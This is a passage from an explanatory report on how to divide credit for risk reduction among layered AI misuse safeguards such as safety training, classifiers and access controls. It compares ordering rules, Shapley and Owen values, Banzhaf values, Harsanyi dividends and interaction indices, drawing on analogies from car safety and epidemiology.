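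The calculation is also more complicated when one risk factor affects another. Ferguson and colleagues describe a programme to improve diet, followed by one to reduce blood pressure. Better diets prevent some cases of disease, so fewer remain for the blood pressure programme to prevent. They also lower some people's blood pressure, leaving less for the second programme to reduce. Earlier calculations usually allowed for the prevented cases but not for the change in blood pressure. When the researchers included such indirect effects in an analysis of ten risk factors for stroke, the most noticeable change was a rise in the fraction attributed to physical inactivity when it came first, as one would expect if exercise also improves blood pressure and waist size.

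Safeguards can affect each other. For example, classifiers can supply the flags that lead to bans. So a developer can't safely calculate each layer's incremental credit from separate scores, and has to test the layers in combination.

### Lives saved by car safety technologies

In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, written for the US road safety agency, Kahane (2015) estimated that technologies such as seat belts and air bags saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Kahane then used one ordering rule to divide that total among the technologies.

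The calculation starts from recorded deaths and works backwards. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes with other vehicles, in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Air bags reduce such deaths by 25.3%, so without them 510 drivers would have died. Belts reduce deaths by 42%, so without belts either, 879 would have died. The steering columns reduce deaths by 12.1%, so with the old rigid columns as well, 1,000 would have died. Together the three technologies saved 619 drivers, and Kahane credits 129 to air bags, 369 to belts and 121 to steering columns.

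Kahane removes the newest technology first, which gives the same credits as adding the oldest first. A technology's date is usually the first model year in which at least half of new vehicles had it. In cars, the dates are 1967 for the steering columns, 1974 for three-point front belts and 1992 for frontal air bags.

If the three percentages held in every combination, adding the newest technology first would credit air bags with saving 253 lives, belts with 314 and steering columns with 52. Nobody can check this from crash records, because no cars had both air bags and rigid columns. The agency's researchers had compared vehicles built just before and just after each technology arrived, so their percentages measured what each technology added to the older ones. This is one of Kahane's main arguments for using chronological order.

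Kahane also discusses the drawbacks. Of two technologies that seem equally effective, the older one gets more credit. Air bags that cover the side windows may have made some older head padding unnecessary, and manufacturers may have removed some of it, but the padding can still get credit for lives that the air bags saved. Seat belts are hard to place in the order because some people wore them long before air bags existed and others started only recently. Kahane accepts these problems because the main purpose was to estimate the total number of lives saved, which is the same in any order.

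Including a newer technology can even raise the credit of an older one. In another example, Kahane starts from 100 recorded deaths and credits belts with saving 97 lives. The cars also had electronic stability control, which helps prevent crashes by braking individual wheels. Once Kahane includes it, the credit for belts rises to 116. Stability control had prevented some crashes, and the calculation puts those crashes back before it removes the belts, so belts get credit for saving some drivers who never crashed.

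The agency also publishes official leave-one-out estimates for some technologies. The estimate for seat belts is the number of additional people who would have died if nobody had worn one and the vehicles had otherwise stayed the same. Kahane's conference paper on the same work gives both sets of figures for 2012.

| Technology | Official estimate | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 12,174 | 15,485 |
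| Frontal air bags | 2,213 | 2,930 |
| Child safety seats | 284 | 357 |

In 1996, the two figures for belts were almost the same, at 10,414 and 10,569, because few newer technologies were on the road. The gap grew as stability control and other technologies spread, though part of it exists because Kahane's figure also includes improvements to the belts themselves. Kahane says the shares do not replace the official estimates. Someone deciding whether to promote belt use today would need the official figure.

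### Reasons to prefer one order

Kahane's rule would be easy to apply to AI safeguards. A developer that added training, then classifiers, then access controls would credit them with 60, 32 and 4 units. It could often measure these figures directly by testing each new layer on top of the existing ones. If the estimate of the unprotected risk stays the same, a fourth layer won't change the credit given to the first three.

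But when a safeguard was installed has little to do with its value. If the developer had installed the same layers in the reverse order, training would get a credit of 6 instead of 60. Installation dates are also unclear when developers keep replacing parts of a stack, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. If a replacement counts as a new layer, the classifiers move to the end of the order and their credit falls from 32 to 16, even if the new version is just as good.

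Adding layers in the order an attack meets them has a practical advantage, because the company can count what each layer stopped from its logs without switching anything off. Suppose every attempt must first pass the access controls, then the model's training, and then a classifier that reads the answer. Out of 100 attempts, access controls stop 50, training stops 30 and the classifier stops 16. The company can count these as long as it can recognise the attempts that each layer stopped. Any other order requires an estimate of what some layer would have done with attempts that never reached it.

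This order is convenient, but it makes the credits depend on where the company happens to put each layer. If the company moved the classifier in front of the model and the pass rates stayed the same, the classifier's credit would rise from 16 to 40 and training's would fall from 30 to 6, even though the same number of attempts would get through. Many stacks also have no single path, since some classifiers run while the model is writing and account reviews cover many conversations. Mason and Tu had a better reason for their order, because smoking affects birth weight. There is a similar reason to count classifiers before the bans that depend on them, but coming earlier in the path isn't enough reason to count a layer first.

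A developer on a tight budget might add the cheapest layer first, then ask whether each more expensive layer removes enough of the remaining risk to justify its price. Suppose access controls cost 1 unit, training costs 2 and classifiers cost 8. The order is then A, T, C, and classifiers remove 16 units of risk, or 2 per unit of cost. They would appear to remove 10 per unit of cost if counted first, but the two cheaper layers could have provided most of that reduction for less.

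But costs can change without any change in safety, and Anthropic's classifiers have already become much cheaper to run. If classifiers became the cheapest layer in the example, their credit would rise from 16 to 80 and training's would fall from 30 to 6. The rule also works badly when a cheap layer depends on an expensive one. Account bans may cost little, but they get no credit if they are added before the classifiers that trigger them.

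The best justified order is the one in which the decisions will be made, because each figure then describes a choice that someone is about to make. A company that has only safety training may plan to decide on classifiers this year and access controls next year. It needs the figure of 32 for the classifiers and, if it adopts them, the figure of 4 for the access controls. A regulator considering access controls for a company that already has the other two layers also needs the figure of 4.

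This is a good reason to calculate a particular increment, but a weak basis for a lasting division of credit. Another company may make the same decisions in a different order. If a board approves classifiers and access controls together, neither comes first, and the relevant figure is the 36 units they add together. The order may also depend on who sets the agenda. With training already in place, classifiers get 32 units if the board considers them before access controls and 16 if it considers them after. A team whose budget depended on that figure would have an incentive to get its proposal heard first. A company with no good reason to prefer any order could weight all six possible orders equally, as the Shapley value does.

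## Averaging over every order: the Shapley value

A layer's Shapley value is its incremental credit averaged over every order in which a developer could add the layers. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 to divide what a group of players gains by cooperating. Here the players are the layers, and the gain is the risk that the stack removes.

In the last section's table for the three-layer example, training's credits in the six orders are 60, 60, 12, 6, 30 and 6. They add up to 174, so their average is 29. The classifiers' credits add up to 264, for an average of 44, and the access controls' credits add up to 138, for an average of 23. The three averages sum to 96 because the credits in every order sum to 96.

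Several orders repeat the same comparison. Training gets 60 in both orders that begin with it and 6 in both orders that end with it. A shorter calculation takes each configuration S of the other layers once and weights it by the fraction of orders in which exactly those layers come before layer i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every configuration S that leaves out layer i, |S| is the number of layers in S, and k! is the number of ways to arrange k things in order. With three layers, the weight is 1/3 when no other layer is on, 1/6 for each case with one other layer, and 1/3 when both others are on. For training this gives

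(1/3 × 60) + (1/6 × 12) + (1/6 × 30) + (1/3 × 6) = 20 + 2 + 5 + 2 = 29.

Counting attempts gives the same number. In any order, the credit for a stopped attempt goes to the first layer that could have stopped it. Each such layer comes first equally often across all the orders, so the Shapley value splits the credit equally among them. Only training could stop 6 of the attempts. Either training or classifiers could stop another 24, either training or access controls another 6, and any of the three layers another 24. Training's share is 6 + 12 + 3 + 8 = 29.

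### The axioms

Shapley derived the average by listing conditions, called axioms, that a division of credit should meet and proving that only one rule meets them all. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) states the theorem with four axioms, which apply to safeguards as follows.

| Axiom | Requirement | A rule that breaks only this axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the risk that the stack removes | Give each layer half its Shapley value |
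| Symmetry | Two layers get equal shares if each adds the same amount to every configuration of the others | Use the credits from one fixed order |
| Null player | A layer that changes the risk in no configuration gets zero | Split the total equally among all layers |
| Additivity | The shares for two harms combined equal the sum of the shares for each harm | Split the total equally among all layers that are not null players |

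Shapley originally listed three axioms, one of which combined efficiency with the null player rule (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). Kargin (2003) states in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* that relaxing any axiom allows infinitely many other rules.

The proof splits the table of v into simple pieces. In each piece, one group of layers removes a fixed amount of risk, but only when the whole group is on. Layers outside the group are null players in that piece, so they get nothing. Layers inside it are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them equal shares of the amount. By additivity, each layer's total credit is the sum of its shares across the pieces. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, write the Shapley value in this form.

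The stack with classifiers and account bans has two pieces: 60 units that classifiers remove alone and 30 that require both layers. The two layers split the 30 equally, so classifiers get 60 + 15 = 75 and bans get 15. When layers overlap, their shared piece is negative. With only training and classifiers, the pieces are 60 for training, 80 for classifiers and −48 for the overlap. Training therefore gets 60 − 24 = 36 and classifiers get 80 − 24 = 56, which add up to the 92 units that the pair removes.

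Shapley's 1953 theorem covered superadditive games, as *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* notes. In these games, two separate groups achieve at least as much together as the sum of what they achieve apart. Overlapping safeguards break that condition because they remove less risk together than the sum of what they remove apart. Later proofs cover such cases. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the division for any single game if they hold for the tables built from that game's own parts. A developer therefore doesn't have to accept the axioms for every possible stack to get a unique answer for its own.

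The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, a working paper that led to a 1985 journal article, Young (1982) kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. This condition means that if a layer's incremental credit rises or stays the same in every configuration, its share must not fall. If better classifiers let through 10% of attempts instead of 20%, their share rises from 44 to 49.5. Training's share falls only from 29 to 27, although its leave-one-out figure halves.

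### Facts about causes and rules of fairness

The axioms combine facts about what the safeguards do with rules for sharing credit. In the example, the stack removes 96 units of risk. This is a causal fact, because it compares the risk with all the layers on to the risk with none. The requirement that the shares add up to exactly 96 is an accounting rule. The null player axiom stays closest to the facts, since it gives no credit to a layer that has no effect in any configuration.

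Symmetry is a rule of fairness. Tests can show whether two layers have the same effects, but not that equal effects deserve equal credit regardless of what the layers cost or when the developer installed them. Kahane deliberately breaks symmetry by using a chronological rule for car safety technologies. The 30 units that need both classifiers and bans are a harder case, because the Shapley value gives each layer 15 of them even though only the bans depend on the other layer. No experiment on the stack could show that 15 and 15 is correct and that 0 and 30 is wrong.

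Additivity requires that dividing the credit in two games separately and adding each player's shares give the same result as dividing the credit in the combined game. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. They found little meaning in the sum of two games when measuring feature importance, which is how much each input to a machine-learning model contributes to its predictions. For safeguards the sum is meaningful, because expected harm from biological misuse and expected harm from cyberattacks can be added if they are in the same unit. A company could therefore divide the credit for reducing each and add the shares, though someone could still reasonably prefer a rule that divides the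 credit for reducing the combined risk differently.

The theorem therefore proves that anyone who accepts the axioms must accept shares of 29, 44 and 23. It doesn't prove that the stack's effect consists of those three parts. A later section covers whether a fair share is also a causal share. Published work sometimes blurs this distinction. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which traces risk in groups of AI agents to their individual actions, presents the axioms as a guarantee that the attribution is "unique and fair", but that guarantee depends on how well the axioms themselves can be justified.

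### Why the shares mislead about cuts

The layers' Shapley values add up to the total risk reduction in all three stacks from the section on leave-one-out figures, but every layer's Shapley value differs from its leave-one-out figure.

| Stack | Shapley values | Leave-one-out figures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | T 29, C 44, A 23 | T 6, C 16, A 4 |
| Redundant | T 25, C 40, A 25 | T 0, C 10, A 10 |
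| Complementary | C 75, B 15 | C 90, B 30 |

Suppose that keeping a layer is worthwhile only if it removes more than 20 units of risk. A developer who relied on Shapley values would keep training in the redundant stack, where its value is 25, and drop account bans in the complementary stack, where their value is 15. Both decisions would be wrong, because dropping training would add no risk, while dropping the bans would add 30 units.

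Of training's 25 units, 20 come from adding it to an unprotected model and 5 from adding it to access controls alone. Neither comparison is relevant to the decision of a developer that already runs classifiers. More generally, with three layers, the Shapley value gives a third of its weight to a layer's effect when nothing else protects the model, and few developers would release a strong model that way. Mason and Tu repeat the same objection from epidemiology, where other researchers had called the scenarios behind such averages unrealistic.

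Ranking layers by their shares can also pick the wrong set to keep. In the redundant stack, training and access controls tie at 25, but classifiers remove 90 units with access controls and only 80 with training. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing training data by Shapley score can be no better than choosing at random unless the measure of success has a suitable form, such as a total that depends only on the sum of a fixed score for each item. The independent stack has this form, because multiplying pass rates is the same as adding their logarithms, and the two layers with the highest shares are the best pair. This is not guaranteed for real stacks with unusual overlap.

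Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, use Shapley values to rate how much each kind of jailbreak helps when a developer trains a model to resist attacks, but they use a separate search to choose which jailbreaks to include. In their experiments, searching directly for a good set worked better than taking the attacks with the highest scores.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it was never meant for deciding which safeguards to cut. Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. For a safeguard, this means estimating what the layer will add before anyone knows which others will be in place. The essay *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. Either would have invented it without the other, so each has a leave-one-out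 figure of zero, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Few people would say that neither contributed anything, and a safety team whose work duplicates another team's could likewise argue that it deserves some credit.

The essay also recommends the Shapley value for making decisions. In one of its examples, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a project worth 15 units, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. If the donors use leave-one-out figures, each gets 15 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both choose the joint project and produce 15 units in total. If they use Shapley values, each gets 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they choose the separate projects and produce 20.

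This shows that leave-one-out figures can be poor incentives when layers depend on each other, but when layers overlap, Shapley values can be the poor incentive instead. Suppose one team has a filter that removes 60 units of risk. A second team can copy it or, for the same cost, build a different filter that removes another 20. Copying leaves the total at 60 and gives each team a Shapley value of 30. Building the different filter raises the total to 80 but gives the second team only 20. A team that maximised its Shapley value would copy the filter, so the essay's claim that such teams also maximise the total doesn't hold in general.

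### What counts as one layer

A safeguard's Shapley value also depends on the number of layers, even when the safeguard stays the same. Suppose training and a classifier each stop the same 80 attempts. Either alone removes 80 units of risk, and both together also remove 80. Each therefore gets a Shapley value of 40, whereas either would get 80 as the only layer.

Now suppose an engineer points out that the classifier has two stages, like the fast filter and slower reviewing model in OpenAI's monitor, and that it blocks nothing unless both are on. If we count each stage as a layer, there are three layers and six possible orders. Training gets 80 in the four orders where at least one stage comes after it, and nothing in the two where both stages come before it, for an average of 53.3. Each stage gets 80 only in the one order where it comes after the other stage and before training, for an average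 of 13.3.

If the classifier is instead two interchangeable copies, either of which could stop all 80 attempts, whichever of the three layers comes first gets credit for all 80. Averaged over every order, training and the two copies get 26.7 each.

| Description of the classifier | Training | Classifier parts | Classifier total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Two stages that need each other | 53.3 | 13.3 each | 26.7 |
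| Two interchangeable copies | 26.7 | 26.7 each | 53.3 |

The risk with and without the whole classifier is the same in every row. Kumar and colleagues proved a similar result for feature importance. When two inputs to a model always have the same value, counting them as two features instead of one changes the importance of every feature, including unrelated ones. The effect could matter for budgets because if the developer of the independent stack ran a second copy of the classifiers, the classifier team's share would rise from 44 to 54.7, even though the residual risk would still be 4.

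Counting an organisation as several players can reduce its partners' credit. In another invented case from *Shapley values*, a government vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders bring in 500,000 more. If the government counts as one player, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000.

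In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a remedy, the Owen value, which puts the layers into groups and averages only over orders in which each group's members are consecutive. For training and a two-stage classifier, this leaves four orders. Training comes before both stages in two of them and after both in the other two, so it gets 40. Each stage gets 80 in one order out of four, or 20. With interchangeable copies, training still gets 40 and each copy gets 20.

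This works because, as He and colleagues explain, a group's total under the Owen value equals the Shapley value it would have if each group were a single player. Splitting a layer inside its group therefore can't change what any other group gets. Owen derived the rule from five axioms: efficiency, additivity, the null player rule, symmetry between groups, and symmetry among the members of a group.

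The Owen value requires someone to choose the groups first, and the choice affects the result. If a company groups training with the first of the two copies, perhaps because the same team runs both, the second copy gets 40 and training only 20. In the independent stack, grouping training and classifiers raises the share of access controls from 23 to 27. OpenAI's stack can count as three layers or six, so even careful engineers could group its parts differently. Grouping is easiest to defend when one part is useless without another, or when a company would only buy or remove the parts together.

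### Average attributable fractions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists developed the same average independently. In 1995, Eide and Gefeller proposed averaging their sequential attributable fractions over every order of removing the risk factors. The result, called the average attributable fraction, has the same formula as the Shapley value. Two years later, Land and Gefeller used the Shapley value by name. As Kargin reports, they found that heart attacks would be 77% less common without smoking and three kinds of abnormal cholesterol level. Of those 77 percentage points, they attributed about 41 to one of the cholesterol abnormalities, 21 to smoking and 8 or less to each of the other two abnormalities.

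Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, compared the method with others. They used a US health survey of 2,217 people aged 40 or over, of whom 279 had cardiovascular disease. The oldest method in the comparison, Levin's formula, looks at one risk factor at a time. If p is the share of people with the risk factor and RR is how many times more likely they are to have the disease, the fraction is

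p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)].

The researchers approximated RR with the odds ratio, a related measure that exaggerates the difference when a disease is common. They also tried adjusting the odds ratios for the other risk factors and removing the factors in two opposite orders. The table gives percentages of all cases.

| Risk factor | Levin's formula | With adjusted odds ratios | Age removed first | Diabetes removed first | Average over all orders |
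|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 65.2 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 13.3 | 30.9 |
| Male sex | 33.6 | 22.8 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| Hypertension | 50.9 | 33.6 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| High cholesterol | 33.8 | 23.0 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Low HDL cholesterol | 21.8 | 17.3 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| Smoking | 34.1 | 26.3 | 3.9 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| Diabetes | 20.4 | 12.2 | 1.3 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Sum | 259.8 | 194.0 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

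Hypertension accounts for 51%, 34% or 16% of cases, depending on the method. Part of the gap comes from adjusting for the other risk factors, because people with high blood pressure are often older or have other problems as well. The rest comes mainly from double counting cases that removing another factor could also have prevented. The order can matter a lot, as with smoking, which accounts for 3.9% of cases in one order and 20.8% in the other.

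Rückinger and colleagues considered the averages the most plausible figures, partly because they don't add up to more than 100%. But the credits from any one order have the same sum, so this is a weak reason to prefer the averages to them. The averages also depend on which factors the researchers include. When they left out hypertension, the total fell by only 3.7 percentage points, and the shares of all six other factors rose, with age going from 30.9% to 37.4%.

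The choice of method doesn't always matter much. Ko, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors in children*, compared methods on national surveys of nearly 8,000 young children and about 15,000 women. Average attributable fractions were close to the results of Levin's formula when the researchers used prevalence ratios. Using odds ratios instead sometimes doubled the figures. A developer whose layers barely overlap would likewise see little difference between first-in figures and Shapley values.

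### Criticisms of Shapley attribution

The heaviest criticism of the Shapley value concerns its use in measuring feature importance, where it is very popular. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" For safeguards, the value at least has a unit, since training's value of 29 is an amount of harm. But adding training lowers the risk by 60, 30, 12 or 6 units, depending on which other safeguards are on, and never by 29. The shares add up to the total risk reduction, but a safeguard's share need not equal the effect of any change someone could make.

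A developer can use each incremental credit to answer a clear question, such as why to add classifiers to a model that already has training. In a discussion of explanations, Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging the answers to all such questions makes sense as a summary, because people usually care about some comparisons more than others. They also note that many data scientists in one study misunderstood a popular software package for Shapley values but still used it to judge whether models were ready for release. Budget holders could easily misunderstand a table of shares and rely on it in the same way.

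Kargin suggests reporting how much a player's credit varies between orders as well as the average. For the three-layer example, the standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, is about 23 units for training, 27 for classifiers and 20 for access controls. Each layer's credit therefore differs widely between orders, which the averages alone don't show. Better measurements of the stack would not shrink these standard deviations, so they aren't margins of error in the usual sense.

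A share of zero can also mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature can matter to a prediction and still get zero, while an irrelevant feature gets some of the credit. A safeguard can have the same problem if it helps in one configuration and does harm in another. For example, a warning message might deter some attackers and remove 10 units of risk by itself. Combined with a classifier that removes 80, the message shows attackers what triggers a block, so the pair removes only 70. The message's share is (10 − 10) / 2 = 0, although deleting it from the pair would lower the risk by 10 units.

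Some objections to using Shapley values for feature importance apply less to safeguards. Researchers who study feature importance have to decide how a model would behave without one of its inputs, often by feeding it combinations of values that never occur in practice. A developer can at least switch off a classifier and test what happens.

### Other ways to weight the comparisons

The Shapley value is one of a family of averages that weight the same incremental credits differently. The best-known alternative is the Banzhaf value, the average effect of adding a layer when every configuration of the other layers has equal weight, as if a coin toss decided whether each was on. Training's four credits are 60, 30, 12 and 6, so its Banzhaf value is 27. Classifiers get 42 and access controls 21.

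These values add up to 90 instead of 96 because the Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, note that it satisfies 2-efficiency instead, which means that if two players merge into one, the merged player gets the sum of their values. A classifier with a Banzhaf value of 40 therefore keeps a total of 40 when an engineer describes it as two parts. But the split still changes training's value, which rises from 40 to 60 if neither part works without the other and falls to 20 if the parts are copies.

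A weighted version of the Banzhaf value replaces the coin toss with another probability, which can be useful when the weights describe something real, such as how often each safeguard works. Suppose that in the redundant stack, classifiers and access controls each work 95% of the time and fail independently. Training adds 30 units when only the classifiers are down, 60 when both are down, and nothing otherwise. Training's weighted value is then (0.05 × 0.95 × 30) + (0.05 × 0.05 × 60), or about 1.6 units. This is the expected loss from dropping training, so a developer could use it to decide whether training is worth its cost as a backup.

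Other variants leave out some of the orders. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to average only over orders that put causes before their effects. For classifiers and account bans, this leaves one order, which gives classifiers 60 and bans 30. If a developer would never add classifiers to a model without safety training, only three of the six orders for the independent stack remain. Training then gets 50, classifiers 21.3 and access controls 24.7. Such restrictions remove irrelevant comparisons, but they make the result depend on how much the analyst knows or assumes about the right order. Analysts can also change the scale before averaging. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, applies Shapley values to the logarithm of risk.

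### The cost of a full table

Calculating a leave-one-out figure for each of n layers takes n + 1 tests, one of the full stack and one without each layer. An exact Shapley value requires the risk of all 2^n configurations, so six layers need 64 tests instead of 7. The number of orders grows even faster, but the orders don't need separate tests because many of them pass through the same configurations. For example, ten layers have 3,628,800 orders but 1,024 configurations.

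With more layers, analysts can sample orders at random. Ferguson and O'Connell consider the exact calculation feasible for up to about ten risk factors and suggest sampling about 1,000 orders beyond that. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. Witter and colleagues found a more efficient method. They test a sample of configurations, fit a simple model that predicts the rest, calculate the model's Shapley values and then correct them with the sampled results. On eight datasets, this method's errors were up to 11 times lower than those of the most popular sampling method.

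Sampling orders is less useful for safeguards, because each test is expensive and some configurations may not exist. Anthropic's main 2025 test, for example, gave no figure for classifiers without safety training. If the two layers act as separate filters, training's Shapley value is between 7 and 14 percentage points, and the classifiers' is between 81.6 and 88.6. Sampling orders differently could not narrow these ranges without a test of the missing configuration.

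## Interaction terms and the choice of scale

A company can report the extra reduction from combining layers separately, without dividing it among them. In the stack with classifiers and account bans, it could report that classifiers alone remove 60 units of risk, that bans alone remove none, and that combining the two removes another 30.

Epidemiologists have a standard measure for such a joint effect. For two exposures, *Attributing Effects to Interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) writes it as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, where p₁₁ is the risk with both exposures, p₀₀ the risk with neither, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ the risks with only one. For treatments that lower risk, *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* (Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli, 2024) reverses the sign, so that a positive figure means extra protection. The paper illustrates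 this with pooled trials of statins and blood pressure drugs. Out of every 1,000 people, about 41 had a major cardiovascular event with neither drug, 39 with statins, 33 with blood pressure drugs and 27 with both. Statins alone therefore prevented about 2 events and blood pressure drugs alone about 8. The combination prevented about 14, which is 4 more than the sum of the separate effects.

The joint effect of 4 could easily be due to chance, because its confidence interval included zero. Joint effects are hard to measure precisely, since errors in all four risk estimates affect the result. In simulations by Nova and colleagues, even 30,000 participants weren't enough for an 80% chance of detecting a joint effect equal to a tenth of the baseline risk.

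### Harsanyi dividends

The game theorist John Harsanyi extended this idea to groups of any size. As *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) defines it, the Harsanyi dividend of a group is what the group achieves minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(B), summed over every smaller group B within S.

These dividends are the simple pieces that the proof of Shapley's theorem uses. In the independent three-layer example, they are as follows.

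| Layers on | Risk removed | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| T | 60 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 80 |
| A | 50 | 50 |
| T, C | 92 | −48 |
| T, A | 80 | −30 |
| C, A | 90 | −40 |
| T, C, A | 96 | +24 |

Training and classifiers have a joint dividend of 92 − 60 − 80 = −48, which corrects for the attempts that their single dividends count twice. The joint dividend of all three layers is 96 − 190 + 118 = 24. Each layer could stop these 24 attempts on its own, so the single dividends count them three times, the pair dividends subtract them three times, and the three-way dividend adds them back once. Its positive sign doesn't mean that the three layers help each other.

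The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the safeguards in its group, so training gets 60 − 24 − 15 + 8 = 29, classifiers get 80 − 24 − 20 + 8 = 44, and access controls get 50 − 15 − 20 + 8 = 23.

The dividends follow from the residual risks by subtraction alone, so two analysts with the same table will get the same dividends, but splitting each dividend equally is a convention. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes the whole family of rules that divide each dividend among its members by some set of weights. The shares add up to the total under all of these rules, and the Shapley value is the one with equal weights. Adding the layers in a fixed order is another such rule, which gives each dividend entirely to the member added last. In the order T, C, A, access controls get 50 − 30 − 40 + 24 = 4, as before.

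*On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games* (2019) describes the selectope, a set of divisions that includes every way of giving each dividend to a single member and every average of those ways. Within this set, training's share can be anything from −18, if it takes on all its overlaps and none of the final 24, to 84, if it does the opposite. Training never raises the risk in this example, so a negative share would be absurd, but requiring the shares to sum to 96 doesn't rule it out.

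Publishing the dividends avoids this choice but produces a long list. Each combination of layers has its own dividend, which makes seven for three layers and 63 for six, so the list contains as much information as the full table and takes as many tests to produce. It suits a safety team that wants to know which layers overlap, but not a budget holder who asked for one number per team.

### The Shapley interaction index

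A shorter report could give one figure for each pair of layers. As *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) recounts, Michel Grabisch extended an existing index for pairs to larger groups in 1997, and he and Marc Roubens derived it from axioms in 1999. It is now called the Shapley interaction index. For layers i and j, it starts from the joint effect of adding both to a set S of other layers,

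v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S),

and averages this over every possible S, with weight |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. With three layers, S is either empty or contains the one remaining layer, and each case has a weight of one half.

| Pair | Joint effect without the third layer | Joint effect with the third layer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and C | −48 | −24 | −36 |
| T and A | −30 | −6 | −18 |
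| C and A | −40 | −16 | −28 |

All three figures are negative, so every pair overlaps on average. A pair's overlap shrinks when the third layer is on because fewer attempts remain that both layers would stop. For example, access controls stop half of all attempts, which halves the overlap between training and classifiers from 48 to 24.

The index shares the Shapley value's weakness of averaging over situations that may not matter to the reader. A developer that will always run access controls needs the −24, not the −36. Calculating the index exactly also requires a value for every configuration, as Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out for interaction indices generally in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*.

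The three Shapley values, the three pair indices and the figure of 24 for the whole group don't add up to the total either, since they sum to 38, not 96. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that Grabisch and Roubens's axioms determine a unique index but leave out efficiency. It also argues that one of those axioms is less natural than the others and serves mainly to make the index unique.

Other indices restore efficiency. The Shapley-Taylor index, when limited to pairs, keeps the first-in figures of 60, 80 and 50 and assigns the pairs −40, −22 and −32, for a total of 96. The overlap between training and classifiers can therefore be 48, 40, 36 or 24 units, depending on the definition, so a company that publishes such a figure has to say which definition it used.

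### The same stack in logarithms

All these interaction terms are measured in units of harm, and they can disappear on another scale. In the independent example, classifiers lower the residual risk from 100 to 20, from 40 to 8, from 50 to 10 or from 20 to 4, depending on which other layers are on. The differences are 80, 32, 40 and 16, but the classifiers divide the risk by five in each case. Training always divides it by 2.5 and access controls always divide it by two, so the full stack divides it by 2.5 × 5 × 2 = 25, lowering it from 100 to 4.

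Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. If we measure what a configuration achieves by log R(no layers) − log R(S), then

log 25 = log 2.5 + log 5 + log 2.

Each layer now gets the same credit in every order, so averaging over the orders doesn't change it. The dividends of every pair and of the whole group are zero.

| Layer | Divides the risk by | Share of the logarithmic reduction | Shapley share in units of harm |
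|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.5 | 28.5% | 30.2% |
| Classifiers | 5 | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Access controls | 2 | 21.5% | 24.0% |

The shares are similar here, but they measure different things. Multiplying 96 units by 50% and crediting classifiers with 48 units would mix the two scales.

If two layers each reduce risk, their effects can't be additive both in units of harm and in logarithms. When one layer alone stops a share s of all attempts and the other alone stops a share t, the pair leaves 1 − s − t of the original risk if their effects add in units of harm. If their effects add in logarithms, the pair leaves (1 − s)(1 − t), which is larger by the overlap, s × t. A claim that two layers interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

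Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the quantity to be divided matters more than the rule for dividing it, because no rule can correct a badly chosen quantity. Their argument is about explanations of machine-learning models, but it also applies to the choice between dividing harm and dividing its logarithm.

### Limits of the logarithmic scale

The logarithmic scale measures proportional cuts in risk, not the amount of harm averted. Suppose a developer can run classifiers for only one of two groups of users of the same size. One group already faces access controls and poses 50 units of risk, while the other has no safeguards and poses 100. Classifiers would divide the risk by five in either group, so they would get the same logarithmic credit. But they would remove 40 units in the first group and 80 in the second, so the developer should choose the second.

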